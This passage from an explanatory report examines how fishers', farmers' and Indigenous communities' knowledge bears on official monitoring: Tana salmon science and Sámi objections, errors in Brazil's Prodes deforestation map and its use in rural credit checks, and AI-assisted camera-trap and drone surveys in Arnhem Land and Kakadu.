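The exploitation rate is the share of the salmon that people catch. If they catch 1,000 kg, about 670 kg are left at a rate of 60%, and 1,500 kg at a rate of 40%. The group used 60% for the main river's population from 2006 to 2016, based on genetic tests of the catch and counts in the tributaries. It used 55% for 2017 and 38% for 2018, the first year of sonar counts. It attributes the fall to less fishing under the new rules, but some of it could come from the change in counting method. But a large error in the old rate would not explain the low sonar counts since then.

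Closing the fishery increased the number of spawners. The average spawning stock in 2021–2023 was 37% higher than in 2013–2020. It then fell by 32% in 2024, because far fewer salmon returned from the sea, and rose by almost 20% in 2025. The group argues that even a small catch does more harm when spawners are scarce, because each female matters more. It recommends no fishing of populations in its worst category, which includes at least 13 of the 14 areas it assessed.

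### Sámi objections

Many Sámi fishers object to how the two governments made these decisions as well as to the science. The Sámi Parliament in Finland complained that the government had not negotiated with it over the 2017 agreement, as Finnish law requires. The right to fish on the Finnish side depends on owning property by the river, so people from elsewhere who own cabins can have rights too. Even with better fish counts, the governments would still have to decide how to share the burden of conservation between those owners and Sámi families who have fished there for generations.

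Other objections concern the evidence. In the thesis *Bivdit Luosa*, Holmberg (2018), a Sámi fisher, argues that biologists treat traditional knowledge as a collection of separate facts. Sámi fishers attribute changes in salmon to many changes in the environment. According to Holmberg, biologists examined each one separately and concluded that none was causing the decline, which left overfishing as the only important cause.

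Several small causes can together produce a large decline. If three changes each kill 15% of the salmon, any one of them may seem too small to explain a collapse, but together they leave 0.85³, or 61%, of the fish, a loss of 39%. The example doesn't show that this happened in the Tana. To show that, researchers would need to measure deaths from each cause and how the causes affect one another.

The biologists' instructions require them to use local knowledge, and they describe one way they have done so. Before they had fish counts for two tributaries, they estimated the exploitation rate there and adjusted it each year, partly based on what local people said about fishing conditions. They revised these estimates when counts became available. This was a practical use of local knowledge, but it also fits Holmberg's complaint, because the biologists had already decided which number they needed.

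*How Traditional Knowledge Comes to Matter in Atlantic Salmon Governance* (Brattland and Mustonen, 2018) compares several ways of involving Sámi fishers in research in Norway and Finland. The projects that came closest to what Indigenous organisations expect of shared research generally had the least influence on policy. The paper suggests learning from the nearby Näätämö river, where the Skolt Sámi help manage the river and produce the research.

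Holmberg is now president of the Saami Council. In *Disappearing salmon*, written after two summers without fishing, he says that the biggest changes have happened in the ocean and that traditional knowledge doesn't explain what caused them. He recommends catching more of the animals that eat salmon and allowing some fishing of the healthier populations.

The 2025 counts give some support to the second idea. Three tributaries reached between 131% and 150% of their targets. The group still advises against fishing there because the tributaries' four-year results are weaker. The group writes that only the Ohcejohka had a four-year probability above 40%, but its table also lists 61% for the Veahčajohka, which would normally belong in a better category under the group's own definitions. Fishing within such a tributary, rather than in the main river, would largely avoid catching salmon from the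 weaker populations. Finland allowed three days of fishing in the Ohcejohka in 2025, but catch reports were too poor to estimate how many salmon people took. Better reports are needed to tell whether a small fishery is safe.

### Changes at sea and in the river

The two sides now agree on more than they did in 2017. The Tana/Teno Monitoring and Research Group still considers overfishing an important cause of the decline, but its latest discussion is mostly about other causes. From 2014 to 2018, an average of about 115 small adult salmon returned to the Ohcejohka for every 1,000 smolts (young salmon) that left for the sea. From 2019 to 2023, the average was 37. The rate fell to 8 per 1,000 in 2024 and rose to 61 in 2025.

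The group suggests that warmer rivers may exhaust smolts on their way to the sea and that gentler ice break-up may let sand cover salmon spawning grounds. Holmberg says Sámi fishers had described environmental changes of this kind. Smolts fitted with transmitters in 2025 also survived very poorly on their way down the river.

One possible cause was a conservation measure, the fence and trap that the authorities installed in the lower Tana in 2023 to remove pink salmon. The group says that even a short delay there might have left smolts too weak to adapt to salt water. The following year, survival fell much more sharply in the Tana than in neighbouring rivers. The comparison with other rivers once strengthened the case that fishing was to blame, but it now suggests that something else was also wrong in the Tana.

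None of this shows that the closure was a mistake, because poor survival reduces the number of salmon that people can safely catch, whatever the cause. The lack of recovery also does not rule out overfishing as an important factor, because salmon take years to mature. The group expected large females from the 2017 spawning to return between 2024 and 2027. On the same schedule, large females from the first spawning after the closure should return between about 2028 and 2031.

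### How reliable is fishers' knowledge?

*The Missing Link Between Local Knowledge and Fisheries Management* summarises the largest body of evidence, a review of 102 studies published between 1999 and 2025. In 85% of the studies, fishers' knowledge revealed at least one sign of overfishing, such as falling catches, smaller fish or lost habitat. Their memories often reached 50 to 80 years further back than official records. This knowledge is especially useful for small-scale fisheries, which employ about 90% of the world's fishers and often have little official data.

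The 85% figure is the share of studies that reported a warning sign, not the share of warnings that independent evidence confirmed, so it doesn't show how often fishers are right. The review was about overfishing, so it probably included few healthy stocks on which fishers could have raised a false alarm. People who said that every stock was in decline would score 100% on this measure. The review therefore gives little information about precision or recall.

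It also notes that climate change or damaged habitat can reduce catches, and it recommends checking fishers' reports against independent data where possible. Several studies found that younger fishers tend to treat the depleted stock they first knew as normal, a problem called shifting baselines. The review covers only peer-reviewed studies in English, so it may miss places where people routinely use local knowledge without publishing research about it.

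Only 8% of the studies described a management measure that authorities had adopted because of fishers' knowledge. Five of those eight measures led to a measurable improvement, which is encouraging, but eight is too few to predict how often others would work. In the cases the review compared, from Canada, Egypt, Fiji, Guyana and the Solomon Islands, local knowledge influenced decisions when communities had recognised rights to the fishery and managers had a duty to respond. The cod fishers had political influence but no procedure that required managers to respond, and the department changed its mind two years after the review the fishers commissioned.

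### Turning a local claim into a test

An observation can be accurate and still not settle a dispute, as with the cod fishers' reports of poor catches. A useful test relies on evidence that would differ depending on which side is right.

| Local claim | Competing explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official cod estimates are too high | The stock is growing but cod are staying offshore | Compare old estimates with later ones for the same years | Later estimates were 29–55% lower |
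| Many bowheads pass out of sight | The population is very small | Listen under the ice and search offshore by air | Whales were there, and estimates rose sharply |
| Environmental changes and predators are harming Tana salmon | Overfishing is the main cause | Reduce fishing and track young salmon | Poor survival found, but the role of each cause remains uncertain |

Access to data mattered in each case. Keats and his colleagues could test the cod estimates because the department had published its old figures, although they had none from before 1980. The bowhead hunters' local government could pay for a survey to test their claim. On the Tana, the governments appoint the scientists, and the closure has ended most of the fishing from which Sámi fishers would normally learn about the salmon.

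Researchers could test the claim about predators by removing more of them from some tributaries than from others and tracking smolts from both groups. By counting the smolts that reach the sea, they could tell whether predator control helps without waiting for adults to return. Fishers could help choose the tributaries and identify where predators gather. Both sides would need to agree beforehand on how large an improvement would count as success, because survival varies widely from year to year.

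Waiting for the adult salmon to return would make it harder for the Sámi to pass on their fishing skills. Holmberg explains that young people learn to make, repair and set salmon nets by fishing with their elders, and his father was nearly 90 when Holmberg wrote. By the time large females from the first spawning after the closure return, young people on the Tana may have gone seven to ten years with little chance to learn.

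## Brazil's deforestation maps and farm loans

On the Tana, fishers who doubt the official salmon counts have to show where the counts went wrong. Brazilian farmers face a similar task when an official map, Prodes, shows deforestation on their land. A national rule requires banks to check Prodes data before they grant rural credit, the main form of public finance for Brazilian farming. If the data show more than a few hectares of clearing since July 2019, the farmer needs documents that justify the clearing or show it didn't happen. The check applied to larger farms for about six weeks in 2026, before the government postponed it to 2027 and 2028.

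Specialists, not AI, draw the Prodes deforestation map from satellite images, and people review all of it. Software then matches the map to farm boundaries. The government's published method for this automated step includes no human review of individual farms.

### How specialists draw the map

Brazil's National Institute for Space Research, INPE, has mapped deforestation in the Amazon since 1988 through its Prodes programme, which now covers the whole country. *O uso dos dados do Prodes para avaliar a conformidade ambiental* (Almeida, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) explains the method for people who use the map to judge whether farms comply with environmental rules. A specialist compares the current year's image with images from the two previous years, looking for changes in colour, texture and shape. The specialist then draws an outline, or polygon, around any area that has lost its native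 vegetation. A digital mask covers land already recorded as cleared, so the same land can't enter the map twice.

Until 2022, INPE relied entirely on people to interpret the images. It is now working on AI tools to automate parts of the job. A senior auditor reviews the whole map and corrects mistakes before publication, according to INPE's *Nota sobre a acurácia dos dados Prodes* (2026). Most of the wildlife projects described earlier could check only a sample. The audit should catch careless outlines, but if one expert mistakes an orchard for forest in a satellite image, the auditor may too.

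The main map of the Amazon forest leaves out clearings smaller than 6.25 hectares. This limit dates from when specialists worked on paper prints at a scale of 1:250,000. The smallest area they mapped was one square millimetre, which represents 6.25 hectares at that scale. INPE has kept the limit so that figures from different years remain comparable. In the rest of the country, the minimum is one hectare.

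### How software matches clearings to farms

The environment ministry uses Prodes to make a list of farms for the banks. Ministério do Meio Ambiente e Mudança do Clima's *Nota Explicativa da Metodologia* describes the steps:

1. Download farm boundaries from the Rural Environmental Registry, where owners declare their own boundaries.
2. Overlay the Prodes polygons from 1 August 2019 onwards.
3. Add up the cleared area on each farm.
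4. List the farms where the total exceeds 6.25 hectares in the Amazon, 5 hectares in the Cerrado savanna and the Pantanal wetlands, or 2 hectares in Brazil's other three biomes.

The ministry writes that a match carries no presumption of illegality, but a farmer with a match can't get a loan until the paperwork is in order. A bank employee who follows the list isn't necessarily showing automation bias, because the employee may have no evidence against the match until the farmer provides it.

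The farm boundaries are less reliable than the deforestation map. Officials have analysed and validated only 7.2% of the registrations, according to *Nota Técnica CNA Nº 09/2026*, which Goulart, Rios and Ananias (2026) wrote for CNA, the national farm confederation. If an owner draws a boundary slightly too far out, the farm can appear to contain part of a neighbour's clearing. Almeida and colleagues therefore advise ignoring any overlap that lies entirely within 60 metres of the farm's edge, and say it should not be grounds for refusing credit. The ministry, by contrast, describes its method as a simple intersection, with no allowance for borders.

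The area limits filter out small mismatches, but a long, narrow one can exceed them. A strip 60 metres wide and 1,050 metres long covers 6.3 hectares, enough to put an Amazon farm on the list. In the Atlantic Forest, where the limit is 2 hectares, a strip of that width needs to be only about 340 metres long.

The list also misses real clearing. INPE puts Amazon forest clearings of 1 to 6.25 hectares in a separate layer and advises against using it to judge farms. If the ministry follows that advice, an owner could clear 20 hectares in four separate 5-hectare patches without appearing on the list. When the ministry described its method, it had Prodes data up to 2025 for the Amazon and the Cerrado but only up to 2023 for the other four biomes, so clearing there after 2023 could not produce a match.

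### Changes to the start date

Brazil's National Monetary Council, made up of the finance and planning ministers and the president of the central bank, adopted the check in December 2024. It has postponed the start twice, most recently in Banco Central do Brasil's *CMN Resolution No. 5,303* (2026). The start dates depend on a farm's size in fiscal modules, a unit of land whose size varies by municipality.

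| Decision | When the check starts |
|---|---|
| Resolution 5.193, December 2024 | 2 January 2026 for all farms |
| Resolution 5.268, December 2025 | 1 April 2026 for farms above four modules; 4 January 2027 for the rest |
| Resolution 5.303, 12 May 2026 | 4 January 2027 for farms above 15 modules; 1 July 2027 for those above four and up to 15; 3 January 2028 for the rest |

According to the finance ministry's *Voto 82/2025–CMN* (Ministério da Fazenda, 2025), banks needed the first postponement to adapt their systems, and small farmers needed more time than large ones. A study for the ministry found that farms with fewer than four modules made up 85% of those that might lose access to credit but only 33% of the cleared area. On average, the larger farms had each cleared about 11 times as much as the smaller ones. Starting with large farms therefore covers most of the clearing while affecting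 few borrowers.

CNA wants to end the check altogether. It helped draft a Senate bill that would tie the conditions for rural credit to Brazil's Forest Code, and it supports a proposal in the lower house to suspend the resolutions. It has also challenged the rule in the Supreme Court. *Adiamento de nova regra do crédito rural beneficia propriedades desmatadas no MT*, published by the news organisation Repórter Brasil on 8 October 2026, still gave January 2028 as the date for full implementation.

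The May resolution also gives agrarian reform settlements and traditional communities until January 2028 if they registered a shared outer boundary. This only postpones a problem with the matching. When many families share one boundary, the software can't identify which family cleared the land, so one family's clearing could affect everyone's credit.

### What the accuracy figures measure

INPE published its accuracy note on 31 March 2026, the day before banks began the check, to answer claims that Prodes often makes mistakes. Outside institutions had tested the maps by examining satellite images at randomly chosen points. The 2022 map was right at 98.8% of 1,495 points in the Amazon and at 94.3% of points in the Cerrado. *Unaccounted for nonforest vegetation loss in the Brazilian Amazon* (Messias, Almeida and colleagues, 2024) reports a figure of 96% for Amazon vegetation other than forest.

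The 2023 map of the Atlantic Forest was 99% accurate at separating natural vegetation from recent clearing, but 88% accurate when the test included older clearings. INPE concluded that every result exceeded 94%, overlooking the 88% figure.

The Amazon test covered only 108 of the region's 229 satellite scenes, but those scenes contained 96% of the clearing found that year, according to INPE's *A taxa consolidada de desmatamento para os nove estados da Amazônia Legal* (2023). A larger limitation is that INPE changed its main source of images for both the Amazon forest and the Cerrado in 2024, so a test of the 2022 map doesn't directly measure the accuracy of the newest maps.

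All these figures are for overall accuracy, the share of all test points where the map is right. That includes points in standing forest, which have no bearing on whether a farm was flagged correctly. A farmer on the list needs to know the map's precision, the share of land marked as cleared that really was cleared.

Adami, Gomes and colleagues (2017), in *A confiabilidade do PRODES*, published the counts needed to work this out for one state, Mato Grosso. They randomly chose 251 points in areas the 2014 map showed as newly cleared and 251 in remaining forest. Three evaluators judged each point using the images behind the map, sharper images from another satellite and a record of how green the land had been over time. The researchers excluded 30 points for reasons such as cloud or disagreement among the evaluators.

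| Prodes map | Evaluators saw forest | Evaluators saw clearing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forest | 248 | 0 | 248 |
| Cleared | 26 | 198 | 224 |

Overall accuracy was 94.5% (446 of 472 points), almost the same as INPE's figure for the Cerrado. But 26 of the 224 points marked as cleared were still forest, an error rate of 11.6%. Given the sample size, the true rate could be from about 8% to 16%.

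The overall figure also depends on how many forest points the test includes. Adami's team took about half of its points from each class, although new clearings covered far less land than forest. Suppose clearings made up 1% of the area and the researchers weighted the results to match. Overall accuracy would then be:

0.99 × 100% + 0.01 × 88.4% ≈ 99.9%

The map would be no better, and 11.6% of the land it marks as cleared would still be forest. High accuracy on a large, easy class hides errors in a small one, as it does with rare species in camera-trap surveys.

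INPE's note doesn't break its main results down in this way. For the Cerrado, it reports 17 errors at 697 points in natural vegetation, an error rate of 2.4%. Since the overall error rate was 5.7%, the rate outside natural vegetation, where the clearings are, must have been higher than 5.7%.

### How many flagged farms are wrong?

The 11.6% figure is the clearest published error rate for the deforestation class, but the results of another study of the 2014 map conflict with it. *Spatial deforestation patterns and the accuracy of deforestation mapping* covered the whole Brazilian Amazon and estimated an overall accuracy of 93%, an omission rate of 7% and a commission rate of 1.5%.

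By the usual definitions of those rates, the map missed 7% of the real clearing, and 1.5% of the land it marked as cleared had not been cleared. The two studies covered different areas, chose their points differently, and may have defined errors differently. Both tested a map that is now 12 years old.

Most of the errors in Mato Grosso were also less serious than they sound. About 70% of the wrong points lay within three pixels, or roughly 90 metres, of a polygon's edge. The specialist had usually found a real clearing and drawn it slightly too large. Only about eight of the 224 points, under 4%, were wrong and lay further inside a polygon. A slightly oversized outline rarely matters on a farm with a 50-hectare clearing, but it can decide the result when the total is close to the limit or the clearing belongs to a neighbour.

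In an undergraduate thesis, *Avaliação da acurácia do sistema de monitoramento do desmatamento Prodes-Cerrado*, Machado (2023) examined 943 Prodes alerts from the Cerrado in the state of Goiás. Analysts with sharper images rejected 182 of them (19%), but 127 of those were duplicates, which often showed real clearing. The analysts rejected only 32 alerts, 3.4% of the total, because the change was seasonal or part of ordinary farming. The thesis covers only one state, but it suggests that a small share of alerts mark land with no real clearing.

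These percentages don't measure the share of farms wrongly on the ministry's list. A farm with five polygons belongs there if the correct ones add up to more than the limit, even if another is wrong. A correct polygon can also put the wrong farm on the list if the farm boundary is inaccurate. To measure the error rate that matters to borrowers, the government could check 500 randomly chosen farms from the list against sharper images, surveyed boundaries and state permits. If 5% were wrongly listed, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 3% to 7%.

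### Complaints and the July 2019 cut-off

INPE also cites the small number of complaints as evidence of the maps' quality. By 2024, landowners and others had contested 683 of about 6.5 million polygons, or 0.01%. INPE removed 2.48% of the contested polygons, changed the date of 43% and left 26% unchanged.

A low number of complaints is weak evidence that the map is accurate, because people complain only when they know about an error and have a reason to correct it. Some owners already had a reason, since meat and soy buyers use Prodes to screen suppliers, but all these complaints came before banks began the credit check. If 1% of the polygons were wrong, there would be about 65,000 errors, and INPE would have removed or re-dated only about 310 of them, or one in 200, after a complaint. No one could tell from the complaints alone whether the map has that many errors or almost none.

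At least 45% of the contested polygons were removed or given a new date. People choose which polygons to contest, so this isn't the error rate of the whole map, but it shows that wrong dates are common among the contested polygons. A wrong year hardly affects a map of total forest loss, but it can decide whether a farmer gets a loan, because the credit rule counts only clearing after 31 July 2019.

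Even a careful specialist can put a clearing on the wrong side of that date. Suppose INPE's images of a farm come from 10 June 2019 and 20 June 2020. If the owner cleared land on 1 July 2019, before the cut-off, the clearing first appears in the 2020 image and is given that image's date. Images only show a clearing after it happens, so treating the image date as the clearing date can only make the clearing seem more recent, which counts against the farmer.

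INPE uses the category "residue" for clearings that specialists should have mapped in an earlier year. It advises against using residue to judge farms, because nobody knows exactly when the clearing happened. The category helps only if the specialist notices that the clearing is old.

INPE made a separate map for a European Union law on deforestation-free imports. The map shows everything cleared by the law's cut-off date, 31 December 2020. It is based on images from around that date and includes clearings as small as half a hectare. A similar map for July 2019, made from archived images, would settle many disputes about clearing dates before they reached a bank.

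### Removed orchards and lawful clearing

Goulart and colleagues describe farmers who lost access to credit and insurance although they had cleared no native vegetation. One had removed an old orchard, and others had prepared fallow land for planting or replaced eucalyptus with coffee. CNA represents farmers and gives no locations or numbers, so these reports show how errors can happen but not how often they do.

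If the reports are accurate, the orchard and eucalyptus cases are map errors. The trees disappeared, but people had planted them, and Prodes is supposed to record only the loss of native vegetation. The mask should have hidden land that INPE had already recorded as cleared, so INPE had probably mistaken the orchard for native vegetation in its baseline map, which dates from 2000 in most of the country. Such a mistake could go unnoticed for two decades, until the owner cut down the trees.

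A more accurate map would not help a farmer who clears native vegetation with a permit, because Prodes correctly records the clearing but does not record whether it was legal. A polygon also stays on the map permanently, even if the vegetation grows back.

| Why the farm is on the list | What is wrong | What the farmer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist took planted trees for native vegetation | The map | Ask INPE for a review, or give the bank a technical report |
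| Clearing is older than its recorded date | The date | Ask INPE for a review, or give the bank a technical report |
| Neighbour's clearing crosses the declared boundary by under 60 metres | The match between the two maps | Give the bank a technical report |
| Owner had a permit | Nothing on the map | Show the bank the permit |
| Owner cleared illegally | Nothing | Agree with the state agency to regularise the property |

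The government could check the list against permits and remove many lawful cases before they reached a bank. The finance ministry tried this in its study with records from Ibama, the federal environmental agency, but those records didn't include every permit the states had issued. The ministry concluded that it could not say which clearings were illegal. The environment ministry's published method doesn't include a permit check.

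### How a farmer appeals

A farmer who thinks the map is wrong can submit an online request for INPE to review it. The request must include the farm's registration number and the 36-character code of each disputed polygon, which the farmer has to find in the map's data files. Photographs and technical reports are optional. INPE rejects incomplete requests by email. If the request is complete, INPE's analysts re-examine the images and send the farmer a technical note within 60 days.

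The farm may stay on the list after a successful appeal. Almeida and colleagues say only that INPE will correct the official data by the next release, and Prodes updates its Amazon and Cerrado maps once a year. The environment ministry updates its list monthly, so a correction can take a few more weeks to appear there. A farmer who applies for a loan shortly before planting could win the appeal and still miss the season, unless the bank accepts a technical report in the meantime.

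Neither agency reviews border overlaps. The ministry refers all disputes about Prodes data to INPE. But INPE does not review an overlap that lies entirely within 60 metres of the farm's edge, because it considers such an overlap acceptable and expects others to ignore it. A farmer on the list for this reason has to persuade the bank instead.

CNA argues that the rule reverses the burden of proof. It says that under the Forest Code, the environmental agency has to identify an offence, and the farmer can present a defence before losing access to credit. Under the new rule, the farmer loses access first and then has to prove that nothing was wrong.

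The argument is weakest for farmers with permits, because they are asking for public finance and need only produce a document they already hold. It is much stronger for farmers whose land the map shows incorrectly. Someone who removed an orchard may have no clearing permit, because the rule's permits are for native vegetation, and may have to pay an expert to show what used to grow there. That farmer can face a harder task than one who cleared native forest with permission.

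Under the May resolution, farmers who cleared land without permission can also qualify for loans by signing an agreement with the state environmental agency to regularise the property. The resolution did not add an allowance for borders or a deadline for removing a farm from the list after a successful appeal.

### Who benefits from the delay

Postponing the check protects farmers from wrong flags, but it also lets owners who cleared land illegally keep borrowing. Repórter Brasil identified farms in Mato Grosso that received subsidised credit in 2026, which banks could have refused if the check had begun in January as planned. Some of those owners might have produced a valid permit or signed an agreement, so the finding doesn't prove that banks would have rejected every loan, but it does show a drawback of the delay that CNA's account leaves out.

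Another Repórter Brasil investigation, *BB and Sicredi released funding for a farm in Brazil* (2026), describes a farm in the state of Piauí where Ibama reported 1,800 hectares of unauthorised Cerrado clearing in August 2024. Later that month, the credit cooperative Sicredi approved a R$600,000 loan for the property. Banco do Brasil released another R$3 million in July 2025. Ibama had embargoed the area, but a court suspended the embargo in November 2024. Courts then reinstated it, suspended it and reinstated it again, but in mid-October 2026 it still had not reappeared in Ibama's system.

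Both loans came before the original start date of January 2026, so the postponement didn't cause them. The case shows the weakness of relying on embargoes, which can disappear from the system while a lawsuit continues. The Prodes check doesn't depend on an embargo, and 1,800 hectares is 360 times the Cerrado limit, too much to blame on a badly drawn boundary.

The government has phased in the check by farm size, but it could also have started with the strongest evidence. Ammar and colleagues' advice to set separate thresholds for detections and decisions would suit this check. Banks could begin with large clearings that lie well inside a farm, clearly happened after July 2019 and have no permit in federal or state records. Small or doubtful cases could wait until INPE had reviewed them. This would protect most of the farmers CNA describes without giving every owner another year or more of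 credit.

A person would still need to investigate some large cases. The owner of the Piauí farm says Ibama mistook the conversion of pasture to cropland for deforestation. A visit now would reveal little because the original vegetation is gone. Older satellite images could show whether the land had looked like pasture for years, and records of cattle or grass seed could support the owner's account. If the images showed undisturbed savanna until 2024 and the owner had no such records, the claim would be hard to believe.

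## Indigenous rangers and camera-trap AI in West Arnhem Land

Indigenous communities in northern Australia have had a say much earlier in the process than Brazilian farmers, who can dispute a deforestation match only after it has put them on a list. Rangers in West Arnhem Land use AI to remove empty camera-trap pictures but still identify the animals themselves. In nearby Kakadu National Park, Aboriginal elders chose where a monitoring project would work, and local people chose what it would measure. Both projects gave local people more control over monitoring, but there is much less evidence that this control made the results more accurate.

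### What the rangers kept for themselves

The Mayh programme, named after a local word for animal, uses camera traps across the Warddeken Indigenous Protected Area to study how land management affects species that matter to local people and to conservation. Rangers run the cameras with Traditional Owners, the Aboriginal people who hold customary rights and responsibilities for the land. In *Indigenous rangers play key role in critical wildlife monitoring*, Morse (2026) reports how Warddeken Land Management brought AI into this work with Charles Darwin University and CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. Their paper, *Reimagining artificial intelligence applications for Indigenous-led community-based wildlife monitoring*, appeared in the journal Conservation Science and Practice.

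After extensive consultation about safeguards, the project used MegaDetector to filter out pictures without animals. People still verified the results and identified the animals. Suzanna Nabulwad, a senior ranger, said it was important to "talk to our elders so we use technology the right way". She also said working with cameras and images made the job more interesting, and that new rangers should learn to do it.

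The software therefore took over the task that requires the least knowledge of animals. Rangers spent more time identifying species and managing land. They also documented local languages, made newsletters and videos, and ran workshops. The Conversation had warned that automated identification could erode the skills people need to correct it. The Warddeken rangers reported that their digital skills grew, although this is a self-report rather than a test result.

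Cara Penton, who works for both Warddeken and the university, said the priority was to protect local voices, knowledge and jobs. She uses the term "strong data" for data that local people have helped to collect, verify and process. They choose how to use it in decisions about Country, the land and waters they belong to and care for.

"Strong" here describes who took part, not the accuracy of the labels. The rangers may well identify local animals more accurately than outsiders would, but showing this would require comparing both groups' labels with an independent set.

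### How much work the software saved

| | Before | With MegaDetector | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images to analyse | 925,088 | 172,290 | 81% |
| Time to process them | 6 months | 2 months | 67% |
| Average processing hours per fortnight | 52.6 | 41.8 | 21% |

The software removed 81% of the images, which Xinhua's *AI cuts wildlife monitoring workload for Indigenous rangers in Australia* (2026) presents as an 81% cut in workload. The workload probably fell by less, because most of the removed images were probably empty, and a person can dismiss an empty picture faster than they can identify an animal.

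The saving in hours depends on the periods the two fortnightly figures cover. If rangers worked 52.6 hours a fortnight for six months before, and 41.8 hours a fortnight for two months afterwards, the total fell from about 690 hours to about 180, or 74%. If both figures are averages over the same length of time, the total fell by only 21%. Rangers also chose to spend more time identifying species, so the hours don't measure the software's speed alone.

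Neither Morse's article nor the university's release, carried in Eco News' *Rangers reimagine AI in wildlife monitoring* (2026), reports how many species were found, MegaDetector's error rate, who chose the camera sites or where the project stores its images. The error rate matters because the software set aside 752,798 pictures. If one in 1,000 showed an animal, about 750 animal pictures would go unseen. Some could show the black-footed tree-rat, a nocturnal rodent that the programme's cameras record. Checking a random sample of the rejected pictures would give an estimate of how many animals the software missed.

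### Geese, turtles and para grass in Kakadu

The earlier project took place in Kakadu, which Parks Australia manages jointly with Traditional Owners. The Aboriginal people there call themselves Bininj or Mungguy. Para grass, which farmers introduced in the 1960s as cattle and buffalo feed, is a serious weed on their floodplains. It grows waist-high, leaves magpie geese with nowhere to nest, and blocks the way to places where families hunt turtles.

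*Using Bininj/Mungguy indicators to monitor the health of Country* (Robinson, Lee and colleagues, 2021) describes how a steering committee of elders from every clan in the park directed the research. The committee chose the Nardab floodplain for work on weeds and Jarrangbarnmi, a gorge in the south, for work on fire. A third site was dropped after a fire in 2019 made it too dangerous to visit. The project employed or involved more than 30 Bininj and Mungguy co-researchers, and Traditional Owners co-wrote the report.

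The idea of using AI came from outside the community. According to National Indigenous Times' *AI and Traditional Knowledge combine to rehabilitate Kakadu National Park*, the programme began with conversations between a Microsoft manager and Cathy Robinson of CSIRO. But CIO's *CSIRO, Microsoft project combines AI with Indigenous knowledge to protect national parks* reports that before the project started, researchers had spent 18 months finding out what Traditional Owners wanted them to study. The owners' priorities could therefore shape how the researchers used the software.

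At Nardab, drones took thousands of high-resolution photos, and a Microsoft image-recognition program turned them into goose counts and maps of para grass. Microsoft says that labelling and interpreting the footage combined Indigenous knowledge, AI and scientific research. Bininj chose to monitor magpie geese and turtles, which they hunt for food, and the health of important cultural sites. A project designed by outsiders might have measured only the area of weeds, which would have shown whether spraying killed the grass but not whether the animals came back.

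Goose numbers rose from 50 to 1,800 in about a year, according to The Canberra Times' *Microsoft teams up with Kakadu's owners*. Counting errors are unlikely to explain this 36-fold rise. If the software had found half the geese in the first survey and all of them in the second, a stable flock would have appeared only to double.

The cause of the increase in geese is less certain. The National Environmental Science Program's *Keeping Country healthy in Kakadu National Park* (2019) attributes it to the spraying of para grass. But geese also fly between wetlands as water levels change, so some of the increase could have happened without the spraying. Counts from similar unsprayed wetlands in the same months would show how much.

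Local people's observations provide a separate check on the direction of the change. Annie Taylor, a Kakadu ranger, said the geese, ducks and turtles had all returned within a year. Na-gangila Bangalang, a Traditional Owner, said people were hunting freshwater turtles again. The AI measured only geese and grass, so a software fault could inflate the goose count but couldn't explain the reports of turtles. These observers knew about the spraying and hoped it would work, which makes their reports weaker evidence than a blind count would be.

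### How local people read the results

Traditional Owners also rated each site from 1 (unhealthy) to 5 (healthy) on five indicators:

- the health and abundance of animals and plants that people eat
- people's access and connection to Country
- training and jobs
- knowledge passing between elders and young people
- knowledge passing between scientists and Indigenous people

A shared dashboard showed these ratings alongside the AI's results. If the goose count rose but the owners still rated the site 2, both sides would have a reason to look again. The owners might have seen something the drone missed, or be rating a different quality, such as whether families could reach the water. Combining everything into one score would hide such a disagreement.

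The ratings also changed what counted as a reason to act. Conservation managers often set a threshold for an ecological measure and act when it is crossed. In Kakadu, a rating of 4 or 5 led to a decision as often as a low one did. A threshold alone would not have prompted the owners' decision after the spraying at Nardab. They rated both the food species and the sharing of knowledge as healthy, then decided to continue the knowledge-sharing work because they considered it essential to keeping the wetland healthy.

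Robinson and colleagues show that local knowledge changed what the project measured, where it worked and what people did with the results. They don't compare the AI's goose counts with counts by people, so their report can't show whether local knowledge made the software more accurate.

### Who controls the images

Traditional Owners at both Kakadu sites worried that drone operators might see sacred sites with restricted access, including some restricted by gender. They also worried that sensitive information might end up in an open database and that they might lose their part in decisions. One owner at Jarrangbarnmi accepted the technology on condition that researchers brought Traditional Owners along to set it up, so that they would still be "learning and listening to Country".

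The project responded with rules under which Indigenous people decide when to use a technology and how it should benefit them. Their family ties to particular places guide where and when it operates, and the project must train local people, especially the young, to use it. The developers also built several layers of privacy into the AI system to protect images of sacred sites. They published the model's code for anyone to use but did not share the project's pictures.

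Ammar and colleagues recommend combining the FAIR and CARE principles for data. Under FAIR, data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. CARE, which was written for Indigenous data, stands for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. The two can conflict because owners have less control over a record when others can reuse it more freely. Licences and labels attached to the data can state which uses a community permits, but they work only if later users respect them.

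Keeping data private can also distort an estimate. Suppose a survey has 40 cameras, five of them at a restricted site, and a species appears on four of those five and on five of the other 35. The species appears on 22.5% of all the cameras, but an analyst who has only the unrestricted data would calculate 14%. The community could avoid this error by releasing the overall total while keeping the pictures and locations private. An outsider couldn't audit the restricted labels, but the community could ask a reviewer it trusts to check a sample.

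### What fishers on the Okavango told researchers

Both Australian projects had AI to work with. *Integration of artificial intelligence for sustainable freshwater fishery governance* (2026), a University of Namibia study, examines the stage before a fishery's managers use AI. It reports interviews with 32 people, mostly fishers and fish vendors, at four landing sites on the Namibian part of the Okavango River. A few environment ministry officials also took part.

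The researchers chose participants to cover different fishing conditions rather than at random, so the interviews can show what kinds of concern exist but not how common they are. Two researchers separately sorted about a fifth of the transcripts by topic, agreed on a common set of categories and applied it to the rest. They also reviewed policy documents and asked informants to check the themes.

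Fishers said their catches had declined, but there were no systematic records to test this. They depended on several species, and most often named catfish and a tilapia they call *mbayena*. The study identifies poor infrastructure, resistance within institutions and a lack of training as the main barriers to AI. It also raises concerns about surveillance and argues that fishers should help design any system, so that it supports local knowledge instead of replacing it.

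Talking with fishers could help developers complete the software's species list before training a model. The fishers mentioned less common fish that a developer looking only at the main commercial species might leave out. They could also say which fish appear only in certain seasons, so that the training pictures include them.

The researchers claim more for AI than their method can support. They write in their summary that the findings demonstrate AI's "transformative potential", but they tested no AI and measured no catches. They mainly asked how to integrate AI, not whether the fishery needed it. A simple record of catches at the landing sites might fill much of the gap at lower cost. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't systematically include senior policymakers, technology developers, conservation groups or the commission that Namibia shares with Angola and Botswana. They also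 acknowledge that the results may not apply in Angola and Botswana.

### Chatbots and knowledge that nobody has written down

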